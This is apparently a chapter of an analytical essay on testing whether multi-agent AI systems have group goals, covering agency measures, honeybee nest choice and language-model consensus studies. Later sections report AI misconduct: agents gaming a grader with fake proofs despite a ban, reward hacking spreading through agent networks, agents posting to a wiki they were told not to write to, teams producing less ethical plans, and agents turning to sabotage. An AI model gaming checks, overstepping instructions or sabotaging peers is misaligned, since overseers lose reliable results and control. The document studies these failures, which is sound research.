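The keyword router sends most customers to the right assistant, so someone who saw only the results might think it wants them to get help. Researchers have developed several ways to test such impressions by experiment or calculation. They designed most of these tests for a single system, so if a test finds a goal in a system made of modules, we still have to establish whether the goal belongs to the whole, to one powerful member, or to whoever gave the instructions.

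### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve does, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse on the middle one of three squares chooses left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

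$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter now makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the opposite side three times out of four. A mouse that is after the cheese should learn to choose left, because it will usually slide to the right. The change has to last for many trials, since the mouse can't respond to something it has had no chance to discover.

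Another experiment tests whether the mouse wants to be on the right only as a way to get cheese. The experimenter gives the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, cheese was its only reason. If it keeps adjusting so that it ends up on the right, it probably wants to be there for some other reason.

It is harder to judge a system that adapted in the past but no longer does. A thermostat isn't an agent by this test, because it would still switch on the heater in a cold room if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, together, as an agent. They treat most systems that learn from reward the same way, because the finished policy doesn't change but training in a different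 environment would have produced a different one.

The rabbit therefore passes while its arbitrator is still learning. Once training stops, it passes only if we count the training as part of the system, and then some of the goal-directedness we find may belong to the programmer. To learn about the system itself, an experimenter has to test it as it runs, without retraining it. This is possible with language models because a model can change course when it reads that a tool now works differently, even though its parameters usually stay fixed during use.

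An example in *Discovering Agents* shows how a system can have a goal that none of its parts has. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor aims to choose the action the critic rates highest. The critic aims only to predict accurately, so it succeeds even when it correctly predicts a tiny reward. Neither part aims for a large reward, but the system as a whole does. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed causal model of this system. In a coarser model that leaves out the exchange between actor and critic, they find one agent that tries to influence the reward. They consider both descriptions accurate.

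The procedure can also find one agent where there are two. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a person and a robot assistant with exactly the same goal, it assigned all the decisions to a single agent, which they acknowledge is a mistake. It could also count a team of language models as one agent merely because they all work for the same score.

The result also depends on what the experimenter measures. Someone who recorded the mouse's position but not the cheese would conclude that the mouse wanted to be on the right-hand square.

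### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Changing the environment shows whether a system adapts, but gives no measure of how strongly it pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure this by how much better the goal predicts the system's choices than chance does. They imagine a chooser that pursues the goal with a certain reliability and is otherwise as random as possible, and adjust its reliability until it predicts the real system as well as it can. For a single choice among $n$ options, the score is

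$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $d$ is the option the system takes, $\pi_\beta(d)$ is the probability that the imaginary chooser takes the same option, and $\beta$ is its reliability. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the system's choices.

Suppose a system has two options and picks the better one 90% of the time. The best-fitting chooser also picks it 90% of the time, so the score is

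$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.33 + 0.69 \approx 0.37$$

The score is measured in nats, a unit of information like the bit but based on natural logarithms. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit, or about 0.69 nats. With two options, a system that always picks the better one scores 0.69, and one that picks at random scores 0. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores only 0.19.

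The score stays the same if we multiply all the rewards by ten, so it avoids the problem of scale that made the rabbit run into the wolf. It is also zero for any outcome the system can't affect.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small grid world where wind could blow the agent towards a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, even a perfect policy got a lower score for pursuing it, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of trying to reach it. They also had an algorithm search for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, and the score for that goal stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of only those squares predicted its moves better than the real goal did. Similarly, we can learn little about a team's goals from its success at an easy task, and the goal that best fits its behaviour may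 be narrower than the one it has.

Any deterministic system gets a perfect score if we suppose that its goal is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. The goal has to concern some consequence, such as whether the customer got a refund. The measure also gives a mouse that always runs away from the cheese the same score, 0.69, as one that always finds it, because the cheese's location predicts their behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that adding a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance would fix this.

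### Choosing between a goal and a list of reactions

Chance is a weak rival, and a goal can beat it even when a simple rule would predict the system better still. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore compare explanations that use goals with explanations that only map inputs to outputs. They call a system that fits the second kind a device. They start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

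$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

$M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over the possible devices.

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the agent explanations, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. Under the device explanations, each move depended only on the triangle's last move and on what was directly in front of it, so a table with 24 entries could describe any device.

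When the triangle went in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the device explanation was almost certainly right. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the necessary 36, because that balloon was hard to reach. Random movement was classified as a device with a probability of 92%, although neither explanation predicted it well. A "device" result may therefore only mean that none of the goals tested explained the behaviour.

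In another trial, the triangle approached one balloon and then turned away to a different one. A single fixed goal predicted this path worse than the table of reactions did. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change occasionally, the agent explanation predicted the path much better than the table. A rabbit that alternates between foraging and fleeing could pass the test in the same way. But the calculation would be identical whether one agent had changed its goal or one sub-agent had handed control to another, so passing doesn't establish that there is only one agent.

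An experimenter could add a more demanding test that compares two explanations of the rabbit's behaviour. In the first, modules with separate goals, food and safety, take turns controlling the rabbit. In the second, the rabbit has a single goal that trades food against safety. The first explanation predicts what the rabbit will do once we know which module is in control. If the second also predicts when control will switch, it explains something that the modules' separate goals do not.

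As with Dennett's stance, the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge, as well as the devices and goals they consider. A purely reactive system can be easier to understand as an agent than as a device. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, part of which can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that part would need an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. They place the thermostat on the borderline because both descriptions of it are about equally simple. Kenton and colleagues object that this method uses only a system's past behaviour, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

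### Information that no member carries alone

All the tests so far can be done without looking inside the system. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks inside a group to test whether its members together carry information about its future that none of them carries alone. This is called synergy. Suppose a lamp is lit only when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help us predict whether the lamp is lit, but we can work it out if we know both.

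Riedl had groups of ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, play a guessing game. Each agent picked a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know the size of the group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 87 and all ten agents reason alike, they may keep alternating between all guessing 8 (a total of 80) and all guessing 9 (a total of 90). They win if seven guess 9 and three guess 8, so the game rewards agents for settling into different roles.

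One measure compares what the group's total error says about its next error with what the members' individual guesses say about it:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive $S$ means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the sum of the members' separate contributions does. The measure can miss synergy when several members carry the same information, because the sum counts that information more than once.

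Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. In the first, agents got only the rules and a suggested search strategy. In the second, each agent also got a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

| | Rules only | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
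|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| What three agents together reveal about the group's next error | About nothing | About nothing | Clearly more than nothing |
| Differences between the agents' roles | Fewest | More | Most |

The groups whose agents thought about one another look most like a unit because their members took different roles and gave information about where the group was heading. But significant synergy between pairs was least common in these groups. Three of their agents together also gave no more information about the group's next error than the most informative two of the three. Riedl's explanation is that the agents could see only the group's result, so each adjusted to the total and they did not form more complicated patterns among themselves.

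The evidence for synergy also depends on the method. Only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the test based on $S$, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the positive result depends on pooling hundreds of groups. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two, the pairwise measure gave opposite results under different baselines. The groups that thought about others were the only ones without significant synergy after a correction for steady trends over time, but the only ones with it when the baseline was simulated agents that searched independently.

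The three sets of instructions led to similar rates of success. Neither synergy nor overlapping information predicted success by itself, but groups that had more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this to illustrate that coordination has to balance integration with differentiation. That is plausible, but the evidence is a statistical association in one game.

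Riedl repeated the game with four other models. Three of them solved it in 51% to 75% of attempts, depending on the model and instructions, and generally showed signs of synergy. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded at most 14% of the time because its groups kept overshooting in both directions. Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, got stuck reasoning about what the other agents would do. It needed an extra instruction to repeat its last guess if it reconsidered more than once.

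Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, because very simple systems can have synergy. The lamp and its two switches, for example, have perfect synergy but no goal. A positive result can show that describing the members one at a time leaves something out. On the functional account, a group agent's goals have to explain something that such a description misses, but we need other tests to find out whether the missing part is a goal.

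### A router and an arbitrator under the same tests

Suppose the keyword router handles equal numbers of refund and password messages and sends 95% of each kind to the right assistant. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, it scores about 0.49 nats for getting customers to the right place, higher than the system that picked the better option 90% of the time. So a high score can't show that the router has a goal.

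Now the company moves refunds to technical support and passwords to billing, without updating the router. The router still follows its word list and gets 5% of the messages right. Its score is still 0.49, because it is now as reliably wrong as it used to be right, and only the minus sign would reveal the failure. The word list predicts where the router sends every message before and after the change, while the supposed goal of helping customers predicts this only before the change.

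A learned arbitrator that receives a reward for each problem solved can do better. Suppose it estimates that billing solves 90% of refund requests and technical support 30%, but after the move billing solves 20% and technical support 90%. If each result shifts the estimate for billing a tenth of the way towards 100% when the request is solved, or towards 0% when it isn't, the estimate falls on average from 90% to 83%, then to about 77%, and drops below 30% after 19 refund requests. The arbitrator then starts sending refunds to technical support, and continues because most of them are solved. The goal of getting problems solved predicts this switch, which a list of the arbitrator's earlier choices would not.

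An experimenter who stopped after ten requests would wrongly conclude that the arbitrator doesn't adapt. If the arbitrator's estimate for technical support had started at 0.1, it might never have switched from billing to technical support, because its estimate for billing would have settled around 0.2. So a system that fails this test may have a goal but explore too little to pursue it well. If the company freezes the arbitrator's estimates, the arbitrator becomes another router with a more complicated list.

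To find out whether a goal persists, the experimenter has to keep the standard of success fixed and change only what it takes to meet it. Rewarding the arbitrator for short conversations instead of solved problems would be a different experiment, because it would change the arbitrator's goal.

### Replacing a module

Replacing one of the parts can also change what success requires. Suppose the company installs a new billing assistant that handles small refunds well but makes mistakes with large ones. The router still sends it every refund. An arbitrator that can see the amounts may learn to send the large refunds elsewhere, so that the system keeps solving problems with a different division of work. Similarly, if we gave the rabbit a FindFood that runs straight past the wolf, an arbitrator that is still learning should come to hand control to AvoidWolf earlier than before.

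The experimenter should check what the system now aims for as well as how much worse it performs. If we replaced FindFood with a module whose goal is to sit in the north-east corner, the rabbit would eat less whatever its goals were. If it still balanced eating against safety as well as it could, it would have kept its goal but lost some of its ability. If it was content to sit in the corner, the earlier goal of finding food probably belonged only to FindFood.

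If one part of a system compensates for another's failure, that is not enough to show that the system as a whole has a goal. Suppose two heaters in a room each have a thermostat set to 20 degrees. If one breaks down, the room gets colder and the other runs for longer. Together they seem to share the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, but each heater's own goal explains everything that happens, and each responds to the other only through the temperature of the air.

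The same problem would arise in Riedl's game. Suppose seven agents guess 9 and three guess 8, hitting the target of 87, and we replace one of the seven with a program that always guesses 12. The total becomes 90, but the other nine may lower their guesses in later rounds until it is 87 again. Every agent has the instruction to help the group reach the target, though, so their individual goals could explain the recovery. A recovery that none of the members was aiming for would be stronger evidence of a group goal. Duplicate agents can also mislead us, since a team with two identical billing assistants will survive the loss of one without reorganising.

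The actor-critic system gives a more convincing result. If we replace the critic with another accurate one, the system still seeks reward. If we keep the accurate critic but install an actor that picks the lowest-rated action, the system avoids reward. If we keep the original actor but install a critic that rates actions by how much noise they make, the system seeks noise. The goal depends on how the two parts work together, so we can't assign it to either alone.

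### Whose goal is it?

To find out whether one member's goal dominates, we can change something relevant only to the other members' goals. Suppose a team of language models reviews software, with one member responsible for security and another for meeting the deadline. If moving the deadline never affects the team's decisions, the security reviewer's goal may explain all of them. If the team accepts slightly more risk as the deadline gets closer, and less when a fault would be expensive, a trade-off between security and the deadline predicts its decisions better than either member's goal does.

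The trade-off between risk and speed might still be the lead agent's own. Replacing the lead partway through a task tests this better if the new lead's instructions favour speed. Any handover loses some information, so the experimenter also needs a comparison in which a lead with the original instructions takes over at the same point. If the team's balance between risk and speed survives both replacements, the lead's preferences don't explain it. The replacement should preferably come from a different developer, because two copies of the same model may make the same trade-off as a result of their common training. The balance would then survive even if the lead had been deciding everything.

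If we only ever ask a team for short reports, we can't tell whether its goal is to write short reports or to follow instructions, so we have to vary the instruction. Suppose we ask for a short report in half of our trials and a long one in the other half, and the team always complies. Its score for wanting short reports is 0, because that goal predicts its choices no better than chance. Its score for wanting to follow instructions is 0.69 nats, the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that for systems that take instructions, the goal being measured has to include the instruction.

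A team as a whole could have obedience as a goal. But if each member obeys the same operator, we can explain the team's obedience as we explained the two heaters. A more informative case would be a team that follows the instruction about length but checks its facts in every trial, even when nobody asks and checking takes longer. We could remove the member that does the checking and see whether another takes over, although its assignment doesn't mention checking. If one does, and this still happens when the members are models from different developers, neither the operator's request nor one member's habit explains the checking. We would still have to read the members' shared standing instructions before attributing the goal to the team, because a single line about accuracy could produce the same result.

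## Looking for undesigned arbitration in groups of language-model agents

The rabbit, Humphrys's house robot and the auction settled disputes among their parts by rules that somebody wrote, or at least learned from rewards that somebody chose. A group of language-model agents may get a good deal done with no such rule and no orchestrator to impose one. Its members may never disagree about anything that matters, or they may disagree and each carry on separately. They may also have developed undesigned arbitration, a way of settling disagreements that nobody built, which biologists have already found in one animal group.

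### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

When a colony of honeybees outgrows its hive, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers. They hang in a cluster on a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. A scout that finds a suitable hollow comes back and performs a waggle dance, which indicates where the hollow is. The better the site, the longer she dances, so good sites attract more visitors, some of whom return and dance too. The swarm has only one queen, so it can't divide itself between two sites.

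If two sites are equally good, each may keep about half the scouts, and the swarm stays on its branch. In 2012 Thomas Seeley and colleagues found out how swarms avoid this by offering them two identical nest boxes and marking the scouts that visited each one. The scouts danced for their own box, but they also butted other dancers, mainly those dancing for the other box, with their heads while giving a short beep. Biologists call this a stop signal. A single signal rarely ends a dance, but *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, a study of foraging, notes that the signals add up until they hold back recruitment.

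It isn't obvious why silencing both sides should break a tie. *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* analyses the problem with a model of the following kind. Let $A$ and $B$ be the shares of scouts supporting two sites of equal value $v$, and $U$ the share that supports neither. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = U(v + vA) - \frac{A}{v} - \sigma AB$$

and the equation for $B$ has the same form. Uncommitted scouts come to support the first site by finding it or by following its dancers. Supporters lose interest more slowly when the site is good, and stop signals from the other camp silence some of them at a rate set by $\sigma$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

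$$\frac{d(A-B)}{dt} = (A-B)\left(vU - \frac{1}{v}\right)$$

So a small lead grows only if the uncommitted share, $U$, is greater than $1/v^2$. The larger camp's extra dancers help only while there are enough uncommitted scouts to recruit. For two sites of value 3, $U$ has to exceed 11%. Without stop signals, the camps settle at about 48% each, which leaves 4% uncommitted, and any lead disappears. With $\sigma$ at 2, they settle at about 44% each, which leaves 12%, and the first chance lead grows until one site wins. For two sites of value 2, the same signals leave 19% uncommitted, less than the 25% needed, so the swarm stays undecided. That can be sensible when both sites are mediocre, because a scout may still find a better one.

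It matters which bees the signals inhibit. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* extends models of nest choice to foraging and compares four forms of inhibition, including one in which bees inhibit others that use the same feeder and one in which they inhibit only those that use a different feeder. The form of inhibition can strongly affect how well a colony adapts when the feeders change.

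The swarm fits the functional account of agency well. Most scouts visit only one site, so no single bee compares the options, yet the swarm's choice depends on how the sites compare. The scouts' signals settle the conflict between their preferences, and then every bee flies to the same site, including those that danced for a different one.

Arbitration is different from convergence. A group converges when its members end up in the same state, for whatever reason. Arbitration requires members with incompatible preferences and a process that settles the conflict. An audience that falls into a common rhythm while clapping has converged, but there was no conflict to settle. If a cabinet outvotes a minister and she carries out the policy while still thinking it is wrong, the cabinet has arbitrated without converging.

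### Agreement with nothing at stake

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested whether language-model agents could agree on an arbitrary choice without a leader. The opinions were just letters, such as "k" and "z", and half the agents in a group started with each. At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and asked it to choose an opinion to support.

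With 50 agents and about ten turns for each, groups running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 trials. Groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. De Marzo and colleagues explain the difference by how strongly a model follows the majority. Let $m$ be the lead of the first opinion, meaning its supporters minus its opponents, divided by the size of the group. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent picks that opinion is close to

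$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

where $\beta$ is the "majority force". Suppose 60 agents out of 100 hold the first opinion, so that $m$ is 0.2. If $\beta$ is 1, an agent picks that opinion with a probability of 0.60, which merely reproduces the present split. If $\beta$ is 3, the probability is 0.77 and the majority grows, and if $\beta$ is 0.5, it is 0.55 and the majority shrinks. A lasting majority therefore needs a $\beta$ above 1.

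Unanimity needs more. Even when all the others agree, an agent has a small probability of picking the other opinion, roughly $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents soon becomes unanimous only if about one agent or fewer strays at a time, which requires

$$\beta \geq \frac{1}{2}\ln N$$

That is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. With a majority force of 2, a group of 1,000 would have about 20 dissenters at any moment, and reaching unanimity could take practically forever.

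Most models also follow the majority less strongly as the group grows, so each of these has a critical size above which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. At 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed the majority much more strongly than agreement requires. They compare these figures with a limit of about 200 for informal human groups. They also started with a group of 150 Llama agents and split any group that failed to agree. The splitting continued until the groups were small enough to be stable.

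The evidence is thinnest for the largest groups, since De Marzo and colleagues timed GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents only once. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. The study found that more capable models could generally reach consensus in larger groups, so current ones may well have higher limits.

These groups converge, but they have no conflicts to arbitrate. Each agent saw a list of the others' opinions without its own and had no memory, so it couldn't defend a position it had held earlier. The formula for $P(m)$ also appears in a simple physical model of a magnet, where each atom tends to line up with the rest, so this kind of convergence doesn't require the group to want anything.

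The experiments came closest to giving agents a real preference when the opinions were "yes" and "no". The models strongly preferred "yes", and some agents went against even a unanimous group, so the formula no longer fitted. A tendency to follow the majority may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when agents care about the result.

The groups that agreed were consistent only in that they ended up with one answer. They fail the condition of having a goal, because a letter that nobody has a reason to prefer isn't a goal. The experiments didn't measure adaptation, because the groups faced no changes to adapt to. They also didn't test whether a group would find the better of two options if its members had different information about them.

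### A dispute about cheating

A group of agents at Google DeepMind did have something to disagree about. Davide Paglieri and colleagues set 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical statements, from easy exercises to open conjectures, and published a case study in September 2026. *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the study in detail (Clark, 2026). The agents could post on a public board, send private messages, and read a library of every submission that an automatic grader had accepted. Under their instructions, cheating was forbidden and a fake proof would earn zero credit.

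In the first 57 minutes the agents solved 37 problems. One of them then found a flaw in the grader, and within another 27 minutes the grader had accepted fake proofs for the remaining 34. Nine agents exploited the flaw readily, and five more did so after hesitating. Another 24 refused and objected. The other 62 never noticed and kept working on problems that were no longer available.

The split is surprising because all the agents ran the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to tbreak, a technology site, they also had the same core instructions, with randomly assigned mathematical personas, and the split between cheats, converts and whistleblowers recurred in independent runs. What each agent happened to see, and when, probably explains part of the split.

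Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 opposed using it, so a vote among them would have gone 24 to 14 against cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that each problem locked permanently to whoever submitted an accepted proof first. Cheating won under this rule because a single agent willing to cheat could close a problem for all the others, and cheating is much faster than proving an open conjecture.

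This system did have arbitration in a thin sense, and its designers had built it, since the first accepted submission determined what the whole group delivered. But the rule gave no weight to objections, and the designers presumably hadn't intended it to settle disputes about honesty. The rule resembles the fixed priority in a layered robot, except that it ranks agents by speed.

The dispute remained unsettled. The objectors warned other agents privately and publicly, filed bug reports, started a boycott and asked the organisers to reopen the problems. Two agents, which Clark calls prover-zeta and prover-iota, cheated and also proposed repairs to the grader. The agents couldn't remove a fake proof from the library or penalise whoever submitted it, and nobody was reading their complaints during the run.

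Unlike a bee swarm, the group had no working stop signal. Each fake proof stayed in the library, where other agents could study it, like a waggle dance that never ends. Objections did not reduce this recruitment, and the success of the cheats drew in some agents that had hesitated. A forum post by skybrian, *a case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, quotes the paper at length and includes the reasoning of one such agent, which decided that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

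Paglieri and colleagues describe the outcome as "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They recommend giving such groups ways to dispute claims, impose increasing penalties for repeated offences, and make rules together. The objections suggest that many of the agents could apply a rule against cheating without being prompted. It is less clear that the group could have governed itself with better tools, because the agents that cheated would have had the same tools and might have used them against the objectors. The sensible next experiment would let any agent suspend a proof until others had reviewed it, and test whether the objectors or the cheating agents prevailed.

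It is also hard to tell how far cheating spreads between agents and how far they arrive at it separately. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) investigates this by planting one cheat in networks of 256 agents. In some networks where each agent had six neighbours, some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. Working in a large team or seeing teammates fail could have led them to cheat without imitating anyone. In the DeepMind case, the agents that took up cheating cited fake proofs in the library when explaining themselves, which is better evidence of influence than the speed of the change.

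The DeepMind group adapted when the problems became hard, switching from solving them to getting fake solutions accepted. Like the agent that pressed a button to reset its needs, it adapted to the measure of success rather than to the task. It failed the test of consistency because it submitted fake proofs while also reporting them as fake. It also failed to pursue its instructed goal of producing genuine proofs. The study didn't measure whether the group had some other goal, but its behaviour doesn't seem to require one, since the decisions of individual agents and the locking rule account for what happened.

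### Dividing the work through devices

Ants can follow an efficient route without communicating directly, because each ant leaves a trail that influences those that come later. Biologists call this coordination through traces in the environment stigmergy. Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler at MIT studied something similar in SwarmWorld, a simulated world for language-model agents.

Soha's *200 AI được đưa vào thế giới ảo*, a Vietnamese news report, describes the design. The experimenters placed 200 agents on a grid of 72 by 54 squares, with materials such as chitin, cellulose and seaweed, and with periodic storms, droughts and pollution. Every agent had the same long-term task, which was to find materials, experiment, and build devices that would make the environment more resilient. The agents also wrote the programs that controlled the devices. None of them had an assigned role.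 The experiment compared four conditions:

| Condition | Agents share a world | Agents can copy one another's programs | Agents can talk, teach and trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No communication | Yes | Yes | No |
| No explicit culture | Yes | No | No |
| Isolated search | No | No | No |

According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), most reuse of technology began with an agent observing a device rather than with a conversation. In one case, an agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied the program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in its own device to compare the two.

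The agents also came to specialise. Some travelled widely to explore and experiment, while others stayed near the devices to build, program and maintain them. Agents switched between these roles as circumstances changed.

At the end, the experimenters removed all the agents and exposed the devices to a series of disasters. The world whose agents had shared a map without explicit culture scored 0.0446 for keeping its services running. Isolated search scored 0.0356, about 20% lower, even though the experimenters had taken its best result on each measure from 100 separate worlds. Part of the difference could come from having many builders in one place, whether or not they took account of one another. *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) concludes that interaction helps most in building and maintaining a whole collection of technologies, and not in finding "one record-setting object".

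Agents can divide labour without arbitration. The agents that preferred thresholds of 0.35 and 0.50 each ended up with their own device, so their disagreement didn't have to be settled. A real test would need a conflict over something that can't be duplicated, such as the only device at a water source. Such conflicts were possible, because agents with full culture could edit the programs in one another's devices. If the last edit to a program always stood, the environment would be arbitrating by order of arrival, much as the DeepMind platform did.

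The agents' changes of role are good evidence of adaptation, but only by individuals. The resilience score is harder to attribute to the group as an agent, because the agents had gone by the time it was measured. A dam can hold back water for years after the beavers have left, and we don't conclude that the dam has goals. Every agent also had the same instruction to improve resilience, so their individual goals could explain a shared result. The experiment didn't measure whether the group's choices were consistent. The paper describes the mature society as neighbourhoods of technology with a few hubs and connections between them, rather than a "globally synchronized collective" or a set of independent agents. If any part of the society was a group agent, a neighbourhood might be a better candidate than the whole.

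### Teams that put business before ethics

The most direct comparison of a team's conduct with that of its members is *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a study by Shen and colleagues on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Ten of its 12 tasks put the agents in a business consultancy, and the other two put them in a software development team. For each task, the researchers scored a team's work and a single agent's work on both business results and ethics.

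In every task, the teams did better than the single agent on business and worse on ethics. *Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* (2026), a blog post about the study, adds that the consultancy scenarios came from real enforcement actions by the US government, and gives the scores for one of them, which concerned profits from loans:

| | Business score | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.1 | 1.0 |
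| Team | 0.8 | 0.35 |

The team gained 0.7 on one scale and lost 0.65 on the other. These scores don't support the post's conclusion that the team was eight times as effective, because the researchers had rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and a ratio between two such scores depends on where the zero is set. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since Anthropic notes that the teams in both settings also found solutions with a high ethics score and a medium business score.

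Anthropic attributes the teams' behaviour to how they divided and coordinated their work, an explanation that doesn't depend on the team having acquired a goal of profit that its members didn't share. In the software tasks, the teams split the work into smaller problems, which individual agents solved in isolation, and no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the system as a whole. In the consultancy, agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or making financial projections, concentrated on those jobs. A single agent was more likely to consider the whole problem. Some team members also paid more attention to ethics than others, and the teams didn't coordinate these differences well.

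On this account, the agents usually didn't weigh ethics against profit, because none of them raised ethical concerns. Similarly, if a rabbit without an AvoidWolf module walked into the wolf, we wouldn't say that its arbitrator had preferred food to safety. The business goal probably survives the division of work more easily than ethics does because each assignment can include it. An agent can improve a financial projection without seeing the rest of the plan, but it may not be able to recognise that a plan is harmful until it sees all the parts together.

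Some real arbitration may have occurred when one member raised an ethical concern and others continued regardless. To find it, an investigator would have to trace those concerns through the messages and check what determined whether the team acted on them. A simpler experiment would make one member responsible for ethics and allow it to send work back. If this restored the ethics score, the original problem was probably that no member had been assigned that responsibility. If the other members found ways around that member, the preference for profit would look more robust.

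The study shows that a team can behave differently from a single agent running the same kind of model. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues more generally in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group may lack properties its members have, and may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has. But a group can gain a capability without gaining a new goal. Two people may be able to lift a piano only together, but that ability doesn't give the pair a wish to move it.

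The teams therefore meet one part of the functional standard, because how a member behaves alone doesn't predict what the team will do. Anthropic's explanation suggests that the members' behaviour inside the team largely does predict it. The comparison doesn't measure whether a team would keep favouring business if its circumstances or members changed, or whether its choices were consistent over time. Another useful test would be to show the finished plan to each member separately. If all of them rejected a plan they had produced together, the team would have a problem like that of the three software reviewers whose majority judgements contradicted each other.

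### Agents that learned to work together

Groups of OpenAI's agents have coordinated without being told to. Clark describes about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left on an obscure German wiki in mid-June 2026. They were supposed to look things up on the web without writing anything there, but they used the wiki to ask for answers and pool results. Their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out.

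Nobody had given the agents this channel, but if they had learned to pursue objectives alongside other agents, as Noam Brown has said of some of OpenAI's models, calling their cooperation spontaneous would be misleading. The same doubt applies to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes as starting with a swarm of agents cheating on a cybersecurity test.

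So "undesigned" has to be a matter of degree. Someone can write a rule for settling disputes, as the designers of the auction did, or can reward agents for succeeding together and let training produce whatever habits of deferring, insisting or compromising work best. In the second case, the designer chooses the goal but not the rule. Even agents trained only on human writing will have been exposed to a great deal about committees, votes and apologies. And if a group's way of settling disputes counted as undesigned only when nothing had shaped it, the bees' way wouldn't count either, because evolution shaped it.

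Arbitration is undesigned if nobody specified how the group should resolve a conflict. OpenAI's training could produce such arbitration, but the wiki isn't evidence that it has, because agents that pool answers all benefit and so have no conflict to resolve.

The evidence is less encouraging when agents have conflicting goals. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of the company's models, reports that agents work well together when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and clear results, but have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no hierarchy. In one of the team's experiments, three Claude agents worked on the same software project with incompatible instructions. The team warns that agents in such shared spaces can turn to sabotage and escalation. Unlike De Marzo's groups, these agents have conflicting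 goals, but they lack a reliable way to settle the conflict.

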